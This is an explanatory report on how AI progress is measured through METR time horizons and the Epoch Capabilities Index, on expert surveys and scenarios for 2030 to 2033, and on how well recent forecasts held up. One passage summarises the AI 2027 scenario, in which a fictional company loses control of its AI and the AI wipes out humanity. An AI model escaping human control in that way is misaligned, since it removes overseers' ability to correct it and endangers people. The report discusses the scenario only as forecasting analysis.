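# How fast AI capabilities will grow to about 2033, and where progress could slow

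## How the pace of AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since about 2019, mainly through large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very large amounts of text and code. Early models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, while the newest can complete programming jobs that take a skilled person days. Researchers, forecasting panels and scenario writers have published very different expectations of what these systems will do by 2030 and in the years just after. They disagree largely because they assume different rates of improvement, so comparing their expectations or checking them against events requires a measure of that rate.

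AI progress is usually measured by capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone sets it a task. Adoption, meaning how far people and firms actually use a capability, can lag far behind, so a company's reluctance to use a model doesn't show how capable the model is. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at the very top of its scale, with tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. A piece about that result in the newsletter Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argued that no such record would by itself persuade American companies to hand work over. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that people need time to fit AI systems into the way they work.

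### The time horizon

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and they don't stay useful for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace a new benchmark and someone writes a harder one, but scores on the two aren't comparable, so nobody can draw a trend line across several years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gets around this by rating every task, easy or hard, on how long a person takes to do it.

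The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out in detail, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. (For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and falls back on expert estimates.) It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, that is, a model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

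$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ the model's chance of completing it, and $b$ the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h_{50}$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The 2025 paper gave 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, and the gap is wider for some models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The gap is large because the curve is shallow. Setting $p=0.8$ in the formula gives $h_{80}=h_{50}/4^{1/b}$, so a fivefold gap means $b$ is about 0.86. With that slope, doubling the length of a task from the 50% point only lowers the chance of success to about 36%,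 and tasks must be much shorter to raise it to 80%. A 99% horizon on the same curve would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one (author's arithmetic; METR does not report 99% values, because it would need many more tasks to measure them).

The curve is shallow because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So at a model's 50% horizon, half of its attempts fail, but the failures are not spread evenly across tasks, and many are on tasks it never solves. Its 80% horizon is at a shorter task length, where few such tasks remain.

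The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. METR also warns that the professionals it timed started each task with as little context as a new hire or freelancer, and that someone who already knew the project would often need less time. The tasks are also tidy. Second Thoughts notes that METR scored its longer tasks at an average of 3.2 out of 16 for "messiness", with none above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The AI researcher Nathan Witkin, quoted in The Indian Express, argued in January 2026 that methodological problems make the evaluation nearly useless. That seems too strong a criticism of the trend, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values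 fell within the old margins of error. It is a fairer criticism of any single value, especially for the newest models, since METR itself calls values above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used until the autumn of 2026.

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. This doubling time has since shortened, and by the spring of 2026 The Indian Express put it at three to four months.

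### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, builds a long trend line by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing. Each model has an unknown ability and each test an unknown difficulty, and a model's expected result depends on the gap between the two and on how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Because many models have taken several overlapping tests, an easy benchmark from 2023 and a hard one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if no model took both. The unit is arbitrary, but about 20 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

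Epoch reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. At 14 to 15 points a year, that makes nearly three doublings a year, or one about every four months (author's arithmetic), which agrees with METR's recent figures. The two measures are not fully independent, though, because both rely heavily on coding and on problems that a program can mark.

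One company's models can also improve faster than the frontier as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a METR review of Anthropic's internal data found the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to its catching up with the leaders.

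### Slowdown, shortfall and plateau

A slowdown means that a measure improves more slowly than it did before. If the time horizon went from doubling every four months to doubling every eight, that would be a severe slowdown, even though the horizon would still nearly triple each year.

A shortfall is the gap between what a forecast or scenario gave for a date and what people measured when the date came. A forecast can miss badly simply because it assumed too much, even if progress hasn't slowed. One example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. Naam reads its chart of a fast takeoff as showing AI systems completing software tasks several months long by late 2026. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models now available. This large shortfall arose while the measured length of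 tasks that AI systems could complete was growing faster than it had before 2024.

It is easy to conclude too early that AI progress has reached a plateau, where improvement nearly stops. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as older models, so progress looked flat on that measure even though the 50% horizon set a record. Within months, METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, on a somewhat larger set of tasks.

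### From 2026 to the end of 2033

Projecting these rates over seven years requires a starting value. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and covers harder tasks than the old suite. Faisal (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. Forty hours is therefore a fair round figure for the 50% horizon, though it rests on second-hand accounts.

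There are 85 months from November 2026 to December 2033. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months throughout, it would be $40\times2^{85/D}$ hours in December 2033. The table shows the author's calculations, and none of its rows is a forecast.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 85 months | 50% horizon in December 2033 | In working time (2,000 hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.5 | about 470 hours | about 3 months |
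| 12 months | 7.1 | about 5,400 hours | 2.7 years |
| 7 months | 12.1 | about 180,000 hours | 90 years |
| 4 months | 21.3 | about 100 million hours | 50,000 years |

The 2033 projections depend far more on the doubling time than on today's horizon. If the true horizon today were 20 hours, every figure in the third column would halve. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%, and would lower 2033 projections based on them by the same 20%. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to six, however, multiplies the 2033 value by four. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's margin of error for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a thirteenfold range, but the rows for 12 and 7 months differ by a factor of 33.

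The lower rows also stop corresponding to identifiable tasks. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. It is hard to name a single task that would take one person 90 years, and METR could not hire anyone to time it. At most, a value of 180,000 hours can mean that length no longer limits the system on tidy software tasks. The curve also doesn't guarantee constant doubling. METR fits an exponential because it describes the record better than a straight line or a runaway curve does. It doesn't fit a curve that levels off because the data show no levelling yet, so tiny differences in the early values would produce wildly different ceilings.

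### Other kinds of work

These measurements all concern software and related tasks. In 2025 METR compared time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

How much a gap in level matters depends on the rate of improvement. A domain whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than that of software is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software level in a little over two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but would take more than thirteen years, well past 2033, if it doubled every two years (author's arithmetic). Different kinds of work need not improve at the same speed. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where costs tend to fall predictably as production grows, but more slowly for wind turbines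 than for solar panels.

Measurements since then show unequal rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The speed-up coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, rose at a constant rate. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not specially trained their models for those conditions. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so the exception is weak evidence. Epoch's more important caution is that the three measures that accelerated cover work a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model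 for successful attempts.

AI models have so far done worse on tasks that only informed people can judge. METR's November update included some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show performance at only one date, so estimating the rate of progress on judgement tasks will require repeated measurements.

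AI capability varies by task even within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Using OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. An estimate from benchmarks is 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. That gap is five doublings, or a lag of 20 months if the horizon on real work grows as fast as the one on benchmarks. Naam finds that the real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If so, the lag lengthens every month.

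## What experts and scenario writers expect by the early 2030s

Forecasts for 2030 differ partly because forecasters assume different rates of progress, but a good deal of the difference comes from the questions they answered. A date or percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the question's exact wording. One survey asks when AI will outperform top professionals in every office job, another asks when a single system will pass four specific tests, and a third asks experts how other experts will vote.

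### LEAP's scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, has surveyed a standing panel of specialists since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of this survey, known as LEAP. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute also polls the general public and superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments were unusually accurate.

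In the summer of 2025, LEAP gave its respondents three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The descriptions concern what AI can do rather than how widely it is used. To count as capable of a task, AI must do it about as reliably as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary over the same time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
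| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few novel solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories make fast but incremental advances | Autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints | AI can replace nearly all staff | No human agent outperforms AI |
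| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer standard |
| Cars and household robots | No car can drive everywhere; robots load dishwashers slowly in some homes | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can; robots load dishwashers in any US home at human speed | Cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers; robots also fix the plumbing |

The average expert put 28% on slow progress and 23% on rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate (author's arithmetic). Murphy and colleagues contrast the 23% with predictions by the heads of leading AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts across the survey, but individuals differed a great deal. Where LEAP let experts state a range, about half of the total variation came from disagreement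 between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The software row already looks dated. If recent models complete half of the well-defined tasks that take a person forty hours, they have passed the slow description and reached the task length in the moderate one. Half is still well short of "almost all", and benchmark tasks are usually easier than client work. Progress could also differ between rows. A panelist in 2030 could find that software matches the rapid column while household robots match the slow one, and would then have to decide which matters more.

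### Objections to the question, and the reply

Critics objected to the choice of scenarios as soon as the results appeared in November 2025. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option to choose, because even the slow scenario includes robots loading dishwashers and AI doing a day's freelance programming. Critics also suspected an anchoring effect, in which an ambitious lowest option pulls every answer upwards. One reader, commenting on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous writer titotal, argued that the slow scenario was more optimistic about household robots than both the forecasting site Metaculus and a bullish Wall Street analyst.

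One of the survey's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that respondents had to pick the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose the slow scenario. The author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to see this. A longer list of scenarios, in the author's view, would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had said that the slow scenario had already come true.

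That fairly describes what respondents could do, but it doesn't make their answers more informative. The 28% includes both people who expect AI to stay at its 2025 level and people who expect five more years of solid gains. Murphy and colleagues' summary describes slow progress as a plateau near current levels, which is hard to reconcile with the dishwashers and the day-long programming jobs. So we can't tell from this figure how many experts expect a plateau.

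The percentages are also hard to interpret because LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, when the institute plans to put the question to them, rather than how likely each scenario was. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it slow, should answer 25% for slow despite giving it no chance. An expert who sees a 51% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone would vote for rapid could reasonably answer either 51% or 100% for rapid, and readers would not know how the expert had arrived at the number.

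The institute first reported the figures as probabilities. After titotal and others objected, it reworded them as the average expert's forecast that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid and 28% will call it slow. The author who replied defended asking about votes by saying that it lets the institute reward accurate answers. That is an advantage when the scenarios are partly a matter of taste, but it means the 23% and 28% should not be read as probabilities.

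A second survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), put the same scenarios to different people and, unlike the first, asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents estimated how likely a panel of experts was to judge each scenario the best match. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters; 401 members of the public also completed the survey.

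| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (expected share of votes) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

All three groups in the lower rows gave more weight to slow progress and less to rapid progress than LEAP's experts appeared to. The wording may explain part of the difference, but the respondents differ too. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, so I would not draw conclusions from a gap of a few points. The AI specialists disagreed most about the slow scenario, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 16.5% to 60%.

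Economic forecasts are a poor substitute for these answers, because someone who predicts modest growth may still expect very capable machines. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and by only 3.5% even if the rapid scenario came true by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts a similar question in June and July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that economic forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive.

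### What the panel expected in 2026

LEAP returned to the overall pace of progress in a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, this time with questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

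The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. These forecasts also depend on a vote, but they give the chance that the vote will pass a threshold, so they are probabilities. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (author's arithmetic, and a rough guide, since the two medians may come from different people).

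These dates are late partly because the definition is so demanding. AI that had surpassed top professionals in every occupation but one would still not count as AGI. The panel still expects large changes well before 2050. On a scale of technological impact where level 8 stands for inventions such as electricity, experts who answered both times raised their average for AI in 2040 from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

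METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a value close to that before the survey closed. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 8 hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037.

Taken together, the experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, and if those take until December 2030, each lasts about 39 months. The superforecasters' figures (3.5 hours, then 8 by December 2028) imply about 20 months per doubling. METR's recent measurements put the doubling time at about four months. The implied rates are this report's calculations, and they would be somewhat faster if respondents had the start of the year in mind.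 They also combine medians from two separate questions, and people who answer "2030" may be picking a round number without working out the growth rate it implies.

Still, on this measure the expert median already implies a slowdown far more severe than any METR has recorded, so it is not a forecast of what happens if current trends continue. The panel may have good reasons for this, or it may merely have failed to extrapolate, and its track record can help to show which.

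### Researchers' dates and Metaculus

The largest sample comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In a 2023 survey, published in 2024, it asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the combined forecast for that question gave a 50% chance by 2116.

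Those two questions sound almost the same, but the answers are 69 years apart, and AI Impacts could not say for certain why. Respondents may think of an occupation as more than a bundle of tasks, or may have had adoption in mind. The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs, which may have made full automation look harder. Whatever the cause, a date from this survey can mislead unless it is quoted with the exact question. Even the newer round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, is dated, because its respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the recent models existed.

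Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts and updates the results continuously. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), assemble a complicated model car given suitable robot hardware, score highly on a broad set of exam questions and solve interview-level programming problems. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post that compares forecasts with Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The post's figures need some care, because its table gives 2040 as the date from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, while Karger and colleagues give 2047. In late July, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October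 2032.

Metaculus's date is about 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. The two forecasts use different definitions, so optimism doesn't explain the whole gap. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests but not meet LEAP's definition because it fell short of a top lawyer, accountant or film editor. But LEAP's definition has no physical component, so a system that had mastered every office job could meet it and still fail Metaculus's model-car test.

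Individual forecasts vary even more. The same scorecard lists Elon Musk at the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at about 50% by 2030, the forecasting group Samotsvety at about 28% by 2030, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy at roughly a decade away. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes a good case for following named people over time. A crowd's forecast may move only because different people are answering, whereas a change in one person's forecast reflects a change of mind.

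### Scenarios without a single forecast

Scenario writers describe possible courses of events, usually without saying how likely each is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts the paths to 2030 into four: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the same four. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or speed up dramatically because AI systems take over part of AI research. The scheme includes an outright stall, the option LEAP's critics found missing, but it has no percentages to compare.

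In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 that officials could use to test policies. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is. In one, "AI Disappoints", capabilities improve only somewhat and users lose patience. Because such scenarios mix capability with politics and adoption, they are more useful for planning than for checking the pace of progress.

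*AI 2027*, a far more specific scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds ever larger data centres and trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that outperforms the best human programmers. Hundreds of thousands of copies speed up the company's work, each generation helps to build the next, and by the end of the year AI is far better than people at AI research. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, which wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and returns to a design that people can monitor.

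The year in the title misled many readers. The authors thought 2027 was a likely year for these events, but their median dates, with even odds of earlier or later, fell after it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three of the project's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, kept pushing back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Press stories in October 2026 about a postponement to 2034 repeated news from January, which predated that reversal.

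### Assumptions, and the step to 2033

A forecast can be wrong because its author misjudged the technology, or because money ran out or a government intervened. The next table lists each source's assumptions about these factors.

| Source | Continued investment | Deliberate pauses | AI speeding up AI research | Last date covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues and Karger and colleagues, three scenarios | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Autonomous researchers appear in the rapid scenario | End of 2030 |
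| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI dates | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Left to respondents | Largely excluded, since science continues undisrupted | Left to respondents | No fixed end |
| Metaculus | Left to forecasters | Left to forecasters | Left to forecasters | No fixed end |
| OECD | Differs between paths | No separate path | Drives the fastest path | 2030 |
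| UK Government Office for Science | Differs between scenarios | Differs between scenarios | No common assumption | 2030 |
| *AI 2027* | Rises steeply | In one of two endings | Drives the whole story | About 2030 |

Most surveys let respondents make their own assumptions about all three matters. If a panelist answers "2060", nobody can tell whether that person doubts the technology or expects governments to halt it. LEAP has tried to fill the gap with separate questions. The median expert on its panel expected yearly private investment in AI to double, from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, on a measure that may leave out much of what public companies spend on data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a round on AI research, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers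 a round that asked when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Because these questions were asked separately, the answers don't show how much later an expert's AGI date would be if investment fell or a pause came.

Only Metaculus has a median close to 2033. The other surveys that give dates require interpolation. If LEAP's overall chance of AGI rises evenly from zero in spring 2026 to 20% at the end of 2039, it reaches about 11% by the end of 2033. The same method gives about 22% for the AI Impacts figures for all tasks, which are 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Metaculus, which uses a different definition, is slightly above 50%. These are the author's calculations, and the interpolations assume an even rise for simplicity. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development would put more of the chance into particular years.

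Estimates for 2033 have to extend the 2030 scenarios, and the result depends on the assumed growth rate. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of eight-hour software jobs at the end of 2030. If that length doubled every two years afterwards, it would be about 23 hours at the end of 2033. If it doubled every year, it would be 64 hours, which is longer than the five-day jobs in the moderate scenario for 2030, though AI would still complete only half of the 64-hour jobs (author's arithmetic).

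## How well recent forecasts of AI progress have done

Most AI forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 whose outcomes are now known underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd judged that they were not far off, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

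Most of the superforecasters, as Murphy and colleagues note, earned the label in geopolitical tournaments. Predicting the status quo is often right in those, but the same habit probably makes forecasts less accurate when a quantity doubles every few months, which may help explain the superforecasters' poor result. The groups' forecasts were in the same order in a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes. The question, which is still open, was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, all experts together 3%, and the five specialists in the field 9%.

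AI researchers have a longer record. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored two AI Impacts surveys that asked about the same 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 gave dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Those who answered in 2022 gave dates that were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached by the time of scoring. This result exaggerates the bias, because the earliest date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so none could yet have proved too early. Better evidence is that ChatGPT met five of the nine milestones three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

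### LEAP's first results

Few of LEAP's questions can be scored yet. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, would be 23% at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but he reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Published accounts of the actual score differ, so this miss deserves less weight than its size suggests.

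AI reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon almost immediately, in April according to Todd. Anthropic had presented Claude Mythos Preview early that month, so the model that met the forecast already existed when the panel began to answer. The panel misjudged how an existing model would score, which is a smaller error than misjudging eight months of future progress. Todd himself forecast 6 hours, which he considers on track.

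The other two results are about adoption and revenue. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may have been too optimistic. By his count, the outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts, including one about mathematics, greatly underestimated the speed of progress.

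Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The people who underestimated what AI could do therefore did not generally underestimate its economic effects so far.

### Benchmarks against revenue and public opinion

A larger set of questions comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. The survey asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and recruited through X and a newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The starting values below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time people were answering.

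| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
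| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores well, but their forecasts were too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. Among those who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The second mistake was about corporate behaviour rather than the speed of AI progress.

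The revenue forecast was off by much more. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date, as the companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Public concern rose far less than the forecasters expected.

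An older analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated benchmark scores, but had overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So the recent tendency to underestimate revenue is not consistent enough to use for correcting new forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too fast

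At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. He explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this could have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over 2 hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but o3 might have caused a one-off jump. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

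He then expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which would bring the horizon to one working week in mid-2027 (author's arithmetic) and two around the start of 2028. The accounts of GPT-6 Astra put the horizon at about a week by November 2026. METR has changed its tasks since, so the comparison is rough, but his corrected forecast seems to have been too slow by at least half a year. The correction was reasonable given the eight months of data behind it, but the trend was different over the next fifteen months.

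Company leaders have made bolder, dated predictions. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. The six months ended in July, and OpenAI's agents still completed without help only a quarter of the company's tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. The early end of his range therefore looks wrong, at least for that kind of work. The 12 months end in January 2027.

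Anthropic has also made a much broader official forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, which expected "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt was sceptical, and METR's finding in November that AI systems still design useless evaluations makes it hard to see the forecast coming true across most disciplines within months.

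Todd's rule that something predicted in six months takes six to 18 may also understate how late company leaders' predictions run. A reader commenting on his earlier article *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Amodei had described something like AGI as two to three years away, and 20 months later still said two to three years. The same reader noted that Elon Musk had promised fully autonomous driving within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Todd's rule summarises recent short-range claims about AI models, so it gives no reason to expect that a promise for 2030 will slip by only a few years.

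### *AI 2027* against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario more than once. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average over categories of prediction, and a plain average of all 15 predictions is 75%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

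The scenario's clearest benchmark error was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.

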